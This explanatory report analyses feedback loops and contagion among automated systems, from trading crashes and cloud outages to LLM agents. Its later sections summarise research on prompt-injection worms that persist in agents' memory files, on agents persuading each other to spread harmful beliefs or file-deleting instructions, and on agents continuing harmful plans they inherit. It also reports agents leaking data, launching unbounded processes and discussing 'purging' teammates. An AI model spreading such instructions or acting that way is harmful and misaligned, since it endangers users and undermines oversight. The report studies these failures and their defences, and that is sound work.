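Even when a failure lasts long enough for people to respond, they may not understand it in time. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a different function, which Knight had abandoned years earlier but never deleted. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, while the eighth ran the old code.

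The old function split a customer's order into many small ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the rest. A working program sends fewer orders as the customer's order fills up, but without this negative feedback, the old function kept sending them indefinitely. From 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second.

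The average loss was about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The table shows what different delays would have cost at that rate.

| Time until somebody stops the program | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.65 seconds (the grandmaster) | $110,000 |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (what happened) | $460 million |

The constant rate is a simplification, because Knight's final loss depended on the prices at which it closed its unwanted positions, roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. But the table shows that human reaction time was a tiny part of the problem. Someone with a working off switch could have reacted a thousand times more slowly than a grandmaster and still prevented more than three quarters of the loss.

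Knight's staff spent the time trying to work out what was wrong. The system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the failure, engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This made the old function run on those servers too, and the losses grew, so removing the software sooner would have made things worse.

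One firm's program caused Knight's loss, and the market as a whole didn't collapse, so it wasn't a cascade. The loss does show how long capable people may take to diagnose a fault even with full access to their own system. In a cascade, part of the cause lies in other firms' programs, which a firm's own staff can't inspect.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

In crypto markets, the exchanges themselves run programs that sell traders' positions. Many traders use borrowed money. A trader with $1,000 might hold a position worth $10,000 in bitcoin, so a 10% fall in the price would erase the trader's own $1,000. Shortly before that point, the exchange automatically sells the position to avoid unpaid losses, which is called liquidation. The sale lowers the price and may trigger more liquidations.

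Suppose exchanges would have to sell $200 million of bitcoin for every 1% fall in its price, and selling $400 million lowers the price by 1%. The loop gain is then 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5, and the liquidations double the original fall. If alarmed buyers withdraw three quarters of their offers, selling $100 million is enough to lower the price by 1%, and the gain rises to 2 even though the exchanges' rules and the traders' debts haven't changed.

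On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped sharply. Over about 24 hours, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to some 1.6 million traders, according to CoinGlass, a company that collects exchange data. This was by far the largest total on record. Traders lost less than the total value of these positions because much of the money was borrowed. CoinGlass warned that the true total was probably higher, since the largest exchange, Binance, didn't publish every liquidation.

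Unlike the Flash Crash, this crash had an obvious outside trigger, and prices would have dropped on the news even if nobody had borrowed anything. That makes it harder to say how much of the fall came from amplification. Estimating it would require knowing, for every exchange at each moment, how many positions were near their limits and what offers to buy existed.

Links between markets broke again. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar on other exchanges. Some traders had used USDe as collateral for loans, and Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange, so it liquidated traders whose collateral was still worth nearly its full value elsewhere. Binance later compensated them and said the wider market had reached its lowest point before USDe fell. If that is right, the faulty valuation added to the damage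 but did not cause the main crash.

Some exchanges also used a procedure that stock markets don't have, called auto-deleveraging. When they couldn't sell a bankrupt trader's position at an acceptable price, they forcibly closed the positions of traders on the winning side. This keeps the exchange solvent, but it can hurt careful traders. Someone who had bet on one coin and against another to balance their risk could have the winning bet closed and be left with the losing one, which would give them a good reason to sell too.

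### Language-model traders

Programs that run on language models now trade in these markets too. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from the brokerage Robinhood of more than 150,000 accounts set up for AI agents to trade as of September 2026. The figure doesn't show how much money these accounts trade or how often.

There is little public evidence about how such agents behave with real money. The best-known test is Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025. It gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures for a little over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 lost about 60%. With one short run per model, luck could account for much of the difference. The combined $60,000 was also far too little to move these markets, so the contest provided no evidence about feedback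 between agents.

Each model received new data and made a decision every two or three minutes, whereas a high-frequency program can respond within a millisecond, over 100,000 times as fast. An agent that decides every three minutes would miss a sub-second crash. It could make one decision during the steepest part of the Flash Crash and about 15 during Knight's 45-minute failure.

Such agents can do harm even though they are slow. In a feedback loop, a delay can cause an overreaction, because the agent responds to a situation that has already passed. An agent that read the E-mini's price at 2:45 and placed its order two minutes later would have sold into the recovery. Language models can also react to information that high-frequency programs mostly can't interpret, such as a long news story. If thousands of agents read the same story and reach the same conclusion, their orders will arrive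 within minutes of one another, which is fast enough to overwhelm a market with few buyers.

Wang and Saxena tested in simulation how language models trade on fake news. They gave three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) shares in a company, then showed them a fake negative headline. All three sold everything. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then built an artificial market with agents that made the same decisions as the models. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold all its shares in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

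They also simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010, without any fake news. Adding 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%. These results show that the models' decisions are similar enough to produce a crash if the agents hold enough of the shares relative to the buyers. The results don't show that 400 agents could crash a real market, where they would usually do far less of the trading and other traders could check whether the headline was true. Similarly, language-model traders in Ross and colleagues' simulated markets did well until everyone read the same false commentary.

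The speed gap between the two kinds of program is also smaller than their decision times suggest, because a language model can write a fast trading program and leave it running, or place stop-loss orders that the broker executes automatically. The model decides slowly, perhaps hours before a crash, but the sale takes place at the speed of the exchange. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. An agent built that way could start selling within milliseconds of a price drop but need a minute to decide to stop.

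## Feedback loops between automated systems outside finance

Even a slow feedback loop can do damage or go unnoticed. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen saw that Amazon listed 17 copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Fifteen were used copies starting at $35.54. The two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, and both prices rose day after day (Nanopolitan, 2011).

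### Two booksellers

Eisen worked out the sellers' rules from the prices, and The Register (2011) quotes his explanation. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule made sense for the seller who used it. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath wanted to be cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that Bordeebook didn't own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order, so it needed a higher price.

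Together the rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, in every cycle. Because the loop gain was above 1, the two listings were enough to start the climb. Ten cycles raise the $2.2 million that Eisen first saw to the peak of $23,698,655.93. A climb from $135 to that peak would take about 51 cycles, so at one cycle a day the loop could have run for seven weeks. The size of bordeebook's markup affected only how fast prices rose, since any markup over 0.17% would have outweighed profnath's discount.

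On 18 April somebody at profnath noticed the price and cut it to $106.23. Bordeebook's program then automatically lowered its price to $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. The cut lowered the price without changing the feedback loop's gain, so the climb would have started again unless one of the sellers also changed its rule. An upper price limit in either program would have stopped the original climb much earlier.

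### Retry storms

A program that gets no answer from a server usually tries again. Retrying helps if the fault is brief, but makes things worse if the server is overloaded. Suppose a shop's website calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which calls a database. If each of the three callers retries up to three times, for a total of four attempts, one click can reach a failing database up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times.

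*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev et al., 2021) describes a class of outages in which a computer system stays in a bad state after the trigger has gone. Similarly, a population of agents can keep an opinion that its members are biased against. Brooker (2021) recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineers and health-care researchers already knew such problems well. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) surveys real incidents. Retries sustained more than half of them, according to slides by Huang (2022).

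*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a retry storm in a small model. Clients send 30 new requests per time step to a server that can answer 35. Another program resends each request every four steps until it is answered. In normal conditions the server keeps up and there are no retries.

With these numbers, the tipping point is about 140 queued requests, which is four steps of work. If a surge in demand leaves a queue of 100, a new request waits about three steps. The server can process five more requests per step than it receives, so it clears the queue in 20 steps. If the surge leaves a queue of 200, a new request waits almost six steps. Every request then goes out at least twice, the load rises from 30 to 60 per step, and the queue grows even though demand is back to normal.

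The failure also gets harder to escape with time. Once the wait reaches 41 steps, each request goes out 11 times, so the server could keep up with only about three new requests per step. This may be why, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues note, operators often have to restart a system or cut off its communication to end such a failure.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace these failures to parts that each stabilise themselves but destabilise one another. Resending lost requests is sensible, and so is answering everything in the queue, but together they can cause a retry storm. This explanation differs from that of earlier researchers, who treat the problem as overload. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, the server wastes time on retries of requests it has already answered, and it could avoid the storm by answering new requests first. They also describe an incident at a large gaming company in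 which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, which doesn't look like overload.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar failure at its data centres in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS describes the failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

The failure began when two copies of the same program interfered with each other. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend, and programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. Three copies of a program install new lists of its addresses in DNS, so that the others can continue if one fails. That night one copy was unusually slow. It checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry, another copy had installed the newest list. The slow copy replaced that list with its old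 one. The other copy, which was deleting old lists, then deleted the one now in use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses and its DNS records in a state that the automation couldn't repair.

| Pacific time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear. |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses. The system that manages physical servers starts to recover and gets stuck. |
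| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of that system. |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system has recovered, but a backlog of network settings is waiting. |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects a new problem with health checks. |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic response to failed health checks. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends. |

The first loop began only after the engineers had fixed the original fault. The management system holds a temporary lease on each physical server, which it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases gradually expired. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. The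 restarts worked because they emptied the queues.

The sequence closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS doesn't use the term. The bad state outlasted its trigger and ended only when people intervened. Outsiders can't calculate the loop gain because AWS hasn't published the number of leases or attempts. The gain was probably close to or above 1, because for almost two hours the system created new work about as fast as it dealt with the old.

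A second loop involved load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. AWS was bringing new servers into service before they had received their network settings, so automatic health checks on them alternately failed and passed. The load balancers therefore kept removing capacity and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays made it remove still more capacity. Working machines came back into service as soon as AWS switched off the automatic removal.

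Customers had trouble for almost 12 hours after the addresses were restored, but the feedback loops caused only part of that delay. Clearing backlogs also took time, and limits that engineers had imposed to aid recovery prevented some customers from getting new servers.

### Agents that keep answering each other

Language-model agents can form feedback loops through ordinary conversation. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers interacted with six agents for two weeks and were encouraged to cause failures. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had long-term memory, an email account, access to the chat platform Discord and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine.

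The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and another refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. The study was designed to show that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate how often they happen.

The researchers also tried four times to trap agents in a loop:

- They asked an agent called Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
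- They asked Ash to monitor a file that each check would modify. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- They asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
- They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days.

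In the last attempt, a question about how agents could coordinate started the loop. Each message prompted one reply, so the loop gain was exactly 1, enough to keep the conversation going but not to make it grow. The agents used only about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or fewer than 300 an hour. They also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The owner eventually stepped in.

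A larger group with the same instruction could behave differently. If three agents each answered every message from the other two, each message would produce two replies, and the twentieth round would contain about a million messages. The number would grow more slowly if agents answered several messages at once. Still, a test with two agents would not reveal the problem, just as a test with ten traders would not reveal it in the invented market.

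The nine-day exchange is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves, because the researchers had told these two to keep replying. They got the idea from an earlier incident, in which an owner panicked at an apparently endless conversation and shut down Flux. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The agents in the study rarely acted without human direction, partly because their scheduling software was faulty. However, a 2025 study by Cemri and others, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found circular exchanges in seven frameworks for teams of agents.

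### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia has a long record of programs responding to each other. Its volunteers run bots that fix links, correct spelling and undo vandalism. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied reverts, edits that undo somebody else's edit, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while each person reverted other people about three times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted this as conflict between bots that were meant to be helpful but whose owners had no formal way to coordinate.

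The averages alone don't establish a conflict, because bots make far more edits than people, and Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) argue that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. For example, when people rename an article, bots update the pages that redirect to it. If people later reverse the change, another bot restores the old redirect, and the record shows one bot reverting another although both did what their owners wanted.

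Geiger and Halfaker examined 561,936 reverts between bots in articles from seven language editions of Wikipedia up to 2016. Link and redirect maintenance made up 95.8% of them. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that article. Only 1.48% of the reverts belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts. By these counts, fewer than 4% of reverts provoked another, an average loop gain below 0.04.

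The data include a huge clean-up in 2013, when a bot removed links that a central database had made redundant. Those one-way reverts inflate the share that went unanswered, but the original claim is still unsupported without them. Of the English reverts from other years, at most 11% were part of an exchange.

The two studies also counted differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair on each article. Two link-fixing bots can revert each other on hundreds of articles without either one undoing one of the other's reverts. Geiger and Halfaker's method is therefore better for finding loops, and they found a few. In each of the two longest, two bots reverted each other 41 times apiece on one article.

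Both teams agree that this activity later became much less common. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe the conflict they observed ended after the central database took over the links in 2013. Geiger and Halfaker also credit stronger rules for approving bots.

### Devices that follow one electricity price

Devices that use less electricity when prices rise can overcorrect if prices lag behind demand, making swings in demand larger instead of smaller. Suppose each hour's price depends on demand in the previous hour, and a cold snap pushes demand 10 megawatts above normal for one hour. The price rises, and heaters and car chargers respond by cutting demand to 15 megawatts below normal. The price then falls, and the devices raise demand to 22.5 megawatts above normal. Each swing is 1.5 times the size of the last (a loop gain of 1.5), so the swings grow until the devices have nothing left to switch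 on or off. With a third as many devices responding, the gain would be 0.5 and the swings would die out.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, construct a scenario in which AI agents operate throughout a smart grid, an electricity network that uses data to balance supply and demand. They identify four patterns that could emerge:

- trading agents that herd and make the market volatile
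- agents that keep prices high without an explicit agreement
- chaotic prices caused by different kinds of agents reacting to each other
- agents that develop their own ways of communicating

They warn that a mistake in such a grid could cause a widespread blackout. They describe their method as exploratory. Such a scenario can show how a failure might happen, but not how likely it is or how large the gain would be.

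Measurements from real homes show a simpler form of synchronisation. In the early 2010s, the EV Project, a US study that recorded the charging of thousands of electric cars, found that demand jumped sharply at midnight in San Diego, when the cheapest rate began. Many drivers had set timers to wait for it. If 10,000 cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts, they draw 70 megawatts when they all start at midnight, but only about 23 megawatts if they are spread evenly over six cheap-rate hours.

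The San Diego peak, however, was more like a common-mode failure, with the start of the cheap rate as the shared cause. It was not a feedback loop, because the utility had fixed its rates in advance and the jump in demand didn't change the price. The peak faded as the batteries filled. A price that responded to demand would create a feedback loop, and the cars might move together from one cheap hour to the next.

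## Contagion of instructions and goals between agents

The two agents that answered each other for nine days were following instructions from researchers. Agents can also pick up an instruction from another agent, act on it and pass it on. Contagion occurs when a harmful state, instruction or loss passes from one agent to the next. Between language-model agents, it can spread as ordinary text.

### How text carries a change

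A language model reads its owner's instructions, messages from other agents and web pages as one long text. Developers can label who wrote each part and train models to give the owner's words more weight, but every part can still influence what the model does next. If agent A tells agent B that the team no longer tests its code before release, B may stop testing and mention the new rule to agent C, even though nobody has changed B's program or its owner's instructions.

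A new session starts without the text of the old one, so the change in B would end with the conversation if B kept no notes. But many agents save notes in files so that they can continue their work later. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, loads several such files into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. Once B has written the rule into one of these files, the rule is loaded each time B starts, with the same standing as something the owner wrote. Zhang and colleagues ran 90 trials with agents that had saved a harmful instruction this way, and in every trial the instruction was still in the file after five restarts. A shared document can also spread the rule to agents that have never exchanged a message with B.

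### The arithmetic of an outbreak

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible model from epidemiology, each agent is either susceptible or infected, and an infected agent that recovers becomes susceptible again. The model suits language-model agents because deleting a bad instruction from an agent's files doesn't by itself make the agent more likely to reject the same instruction next time.

The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of agents that one infected agent goes on to infect when all the others are still susceptible:

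R0 = contacts per cycle × probability of adoption per contact ÷ probability of recovery per cycle

Suppose an infected agent contacts 5 others in each cycle, and each has a 2% chance of adopting the instruction. The infected agent has a 5% chance of recovering in each cycle, perhaps because its owner notices the problem. On average, it therefore infects 0.1 agents per cycle and stays infected for 20 cycles, so R0 = 5 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 2.

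At first the number of infected agents grows by about 5% a cycle and doubles every 14 cycles. Growth then slows, because more and more of the contacts are already infected. If i is the infected share of the population, it changes in each cycle by

0.1 × i × (1 − i) − 0.05 × i

which is zero when i = 0.5. Half the agents are then infected at any time, though not always the same ones. In general the share settles at 1 − 1/R0. An outbreak isn't certain even when R0 is above 1. In this example, an infection that starts with a single agent has nearly a 50% chance of dying out by luck before it takes hold.

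If the owners add a warning to their agents' instructions that cuts adoption to 0.5%, R0 falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. One infected agent then leads, on average, to two infections, counting its own, just as a loop gain of 0.5 doubled the shock in the invented market.

So a warning can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection or reaching every agent. If a share w of the agents has the warning, R0 is 2 − 1.5w, which drops below 1 once w exceeds two thirds. These results assume that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, which is rarely true of real networks, where a few agents may have most of the contacts.

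### Ideas that agents talk each other into

Researchers demonstrated self-copying prompts in 2024. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, spread between AI email assistants. Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, began with a manipulated image in one agent's memory and spread through simulated populations as agents met in pairs. Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection spread in a similar way through text. These attacks relied on shared memory that stores incoming material unchanged, so the software did the copying and no agent had to be persuaded.

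*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder kind of spread, in which one agent has to persuade another to adopt an idea and pass it on. The researchers were all employees or fellows at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

In their first setting, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns. The researchers gave one agent a belief and the aim of spreading it, and allowed it only to send messages. At the end, they warned the other five that their conversations were about to be erased and let them write a last note in their memory files. A language model scored each file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning that it clearly advocated the belief. This strict measure can miss an agent that took up an idea without writing it down. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on one belief because it didn't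 write to its memory file, apparently for lack of skill.

Two of the beliefs were mostly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of AI over people and of one country over the rest). The harmless ones generally spread more easily. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls. When the belief was AI dominance, Gemini 3 Flash agents dropped their tasks and discussed "purging" teammates who hadn't joined, even when both agents in an exchange had started out uninfected. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Only one of 20 trials had an agent that tried to send a command to the cloud system hosting it.

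The spread of beliefs depended heavily on the shape of the network. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, who could reach the rest, the beliefs usually failed to get past that teammate. The researchers had developed their messages in a team where everyone could reach everyone, so no teammate had needed to pass them on.

Their second setting imitates a large, loose network. Two agents meet and take ten turns each, then lose the conversation and keep only their files. An agent counts as infected if its files contain the idea and would probably lead it to spread the idea again. Newly infected agents then meet fresh ones, for up to ten rounds.

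Beliefs often changed as they spread between agents. One argument for American dominance turned into a claim that the agents depended on the Linux computers they ran on. Infection rates didn't fall as the original content faded, so a count of infected agents can overstate how far the original idea has spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested instructions to do something, ranging from leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Agents that saved the instruction in the memory file loaded at start-up infected their next contact 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. Most agents in the second group never mentioned the instruction again. At the 55% rate, an outbreak would grow if each infected agent talked to two new agents before somebody cleaned its files.

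The table compares four models across the two settings.

| Model | Belief in AI dominance, coding team | Instructions to act, pairs of agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Immune | Immune |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Immune | Susceptible |
| GPT-5.4 | Immune | About as susceptible as Haiku |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Susceptible | Susceptible |

The newer and larger models tended to resist better, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, so capability isn't a reliable guide to resistance. The two middle rows suggest that a model can reject an openly harmful belief and still pass on a harmful instruction that looks useful. Haiku spread the instruction to delete files but none of the harmful beliefs.

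Some of these differences may come from the messages, which the researchers tuned to Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. A low rate in another model could mean only that messages written for those two didn't work on it. This is less of a concern with Sonnet, because the researchers also tried to develop messages that worked on it and failed.

Idle agents and those with no defined role were the easiest to infect. Having a task limited the spread mainly by distracting infected agents from passing the idea on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.

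### A warning that worked

The most effective defence was a one-paragraph warning. It told agents that some others carried self-spreading ideas, and to refuse any request that came with an instruction to pass it on. No agent with this warning became infected in the main comparison. The researchers then tried to defeat the warning with more than 150 messages, tested on Haiku agents, and none spread beyond the first contact.

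In many conversations, the agent with the warning also persuaded the infected agent to clean its own files. In the epidemic model, such a warning both lowers adoption and raises recovery. Doubling recovery alone, from 5% to 10% in the worked example, would lower R0 from 2 to 1.

The warning may have worked partly because all the messages it was tested against contained an open request to be passed on. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that messages without a clear request died out, but they can't rule out a subtler one that would spread despite the warning. They searched for such messages only against Haiku.

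They also looked for self-spreading ideas among real agents, in a collection of Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. Some 2,000 posts by about 400 authors looked like attempts to spread such ideas. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted at matching, regular intervals wrote most of the messages, and other agents' posts stopped soon after theirs did. Some agents had followed the instruction in the messages, but there was no sign that they had passed it on. A pseudo-religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter began posting less, though humans may have helped spread it.

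If these posts are typical, R0 on Moltbook was below 1. That fits the evidence that its agents rarely hold real conversations. It also fits the researchers' experiment on a local copy of the site, where the same methods failed to spread messages. The researchers had moderate success only with a hybrid that spread partly like a conventional computer virus. They describe the overall risk as real but currently limited.

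### Inheriting an unfinished plan

An agent may take over work that another agent has already steered in a bad direction. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 simulated office and technical tasks, such as handling a refund or releasing software. Each task had three versions. In the first, the agent received a legitimate request, and in the second, a harmful one. In the third, it inherited a record in which another model had accepted the harmful request, gathered information and was about to act, and the new instruction was simply to continue.

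The table shows how often each model then carried out the harmful action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The headline comparison, 0–5% against 40–95%, mixes two effects, because the inherited record contains both the harmful request and the other model's work on it. Compared with the direct request, which is a fairer baseline, inheriting the plan added 5 to 45 percentage points, and the increase was statistically clear for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. A test of whether those two models refuse harmful requests would considerably underestimate how often they carry out harmful work that another agent has begun.

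Whether the inherited part of the plan included a complete action mattered more than how much of the plan an agent inherited. DeepSeek did no harm when it inherited the first 75% of the record, but it did harm in 85% of cases when it inherited the whole record. With the partial records, it also never completed the task safely. It stalled or ran out of time, so the absence of harm isn't evidence that it recognised the plan as harmful.

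Wu and colleagues use these results to support an epidemic account of how groups of agents get out of control, prompted partly by the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. In their account, agents rarely start harmful behaviour but readily continue it, so one rare deviation may be enough to set off a group. If agents deviate on average once in a million decisions, a population that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one deviation. Better training could make the first case rarer without changing R0, which depends on how the behaviour spreads afterwards.

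The experiment tested only one step in such a chain, whether an agent acted on a plan that the researchers had placed in its history. It didn't test whether the agent would pass the plan on. A separate audit found that some supposedly independent test runs could exchange information, but no agents used those routes in the study. Wu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an autonomous outbreak and that R0 can't be inferred from their harm rates.

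The low rate on normal tasks is also uncertain, because each model attempted each version of a task only once. Zero harmful actions in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

### A reproduction number of 21 to 32

Zhang and colleagues tested a self-copying instruction on unmodified OpenClaw agents in a private network, running 2,250 trials across five models. A trial succeeded if the target saved the instruction, carried it out after a restart and passed it on. Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. They then estimated an R0 of 21 to 32 and projected that 95–97% of 40,000 agents would end up infected.

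Only the success rates come from the experiment. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent reaches five others per cycle, that all agents mix evenly, and that owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle. With these inputs, the simple formula gives an R0 of 40 to 84. Their figure is lower because they first use logarithms to convert the per-cycle rates to continuous rates.

The table shows how R0 changes under other assumptions. The first two rows use their inputs, and 63% is the average success rate across the five models.

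| Contacts per cycle | Adoption | Recovery per cycle | R0, simple formula | R0, with their conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 40 | 21 |
| 5 | 84% | 5% | 84 | 32 |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 every ten cycles | 63% | 5% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 every ten cycles | 37% | 5% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the fourth row, the two formulas give different answers about whether there would be an outbreak. When owners clean up half of all infections in a cycle, it matters whether they can also catch the ones that began in that cycle. The conversion in effect assumes they can.

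The number of contacts is probably the weakest assumption. In the trials, an infected agent could make three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt, so five targets per cycle could mean up to 120 turns, with no other messages competing for the targets' attention and no person watching. The first attempt alone succeeded 22% to 62% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real spread would be slower and less successful at each step.

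The instruction also weakened when agents had to write it out again, surviving an average of 3.0 of five possible steps, compared with 4.1 to 4.8 when it travelled as a web page or an installable add-on. The epidemic model leaves out this decay, so its fifth copy is as infectious as its first.

The range of 21 to 32 therefore applies only to an imagined population of unprotected agents in constant, undisturbed contact. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that, if adoption is anywhere near 40–84%, even quite rare contact can keep an outbreak going unless owners clean up quickly.

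Warnings also did much less here than in the study of mind viruses. Zhang and colleagues added security instructions taken from the OpenClaw community, and the strictest reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%. At that rate, with five contacts and 5% recovery, the simple formula still gives an R0 of 37. They observed that the protective rule and the harmful instruction were often in the same file, and that the model treated them as equally important and followed the more specific one.

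The two results may be compatible. The warning that worked described the exact pattern to refuse, a request that comes with an order to pass it on. The one that mostly failed was against agents changing their own files on other people's instructions. The models also differed, and some of Zhang and colleagues' trials used add-ons, which agents trusted more than messages. Testing each warning against the other study's messages would show which of these differences matters.

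Sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to a temporary environment, cut the attack's success to zero whatever the model did, because the agent could no longer make lasting changes to its own instructions. Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped the harmful action but not the spread, because agents still saved the instruction and passed it on. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had the sandbox switched on.

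### What the defences cost

Agents that distrust each other's messages are harder to infect, but they also work together less well. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats the trade-off between security, performance and coordination as a basic part of the field. Peigné and colleagues studied the spread of malicious instructions among agents in a simulated chemical plant, and called the trade-off the "multi-agent security tax" in a 2025 paper of that name. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the result, defences that slowed the spread could also impair collaboration. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the same tax on efficiency and task performance, and lists secure coordination at scale as an open problem.

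The warning against mind viruses could also make agents refuse legitimate messages. It tells them to refuse requests that they are asked to pass on, which would include a team leader's message to "use the new file format and tell the others". Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and the warning blocks all of those but makes agents refuse 1% of legitimate messages. They would then reject about ten legitimate messages for every harmful one. That may be acceptable in a bank's payment system but too many for a team drafting a brochure.

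Cutting contacts is a blunter measure than the warning because it blocks useful messages as well as harmful ones. In the worked example, going from five contacts per cycle to two lowers R0 from 2 to 0.8 but removes 60% of both kinds of message. The warning in that example lowers R0 to 0.5 while keeping all five contacts.

How much usefulness an agent loses to sandboxing depends on what the agent is for. An agent that can't permanently change its own instructions probably can't save useful lessons there either. Other controls take up people's time. Zhang and colleagues mention an OpenClaw operator who found that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and downgraded the software to avoid it.

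## How network structure decides whether a failure spreads

The epidemic calculation for self-copying instructions leaves out who is in contact with whom. Network scientists describe a population as nodes, usually the agents, and links between nodes that can affect each other. The same links can stop one kind of failure and spread another, depending on what passes along them and how each agent responds.

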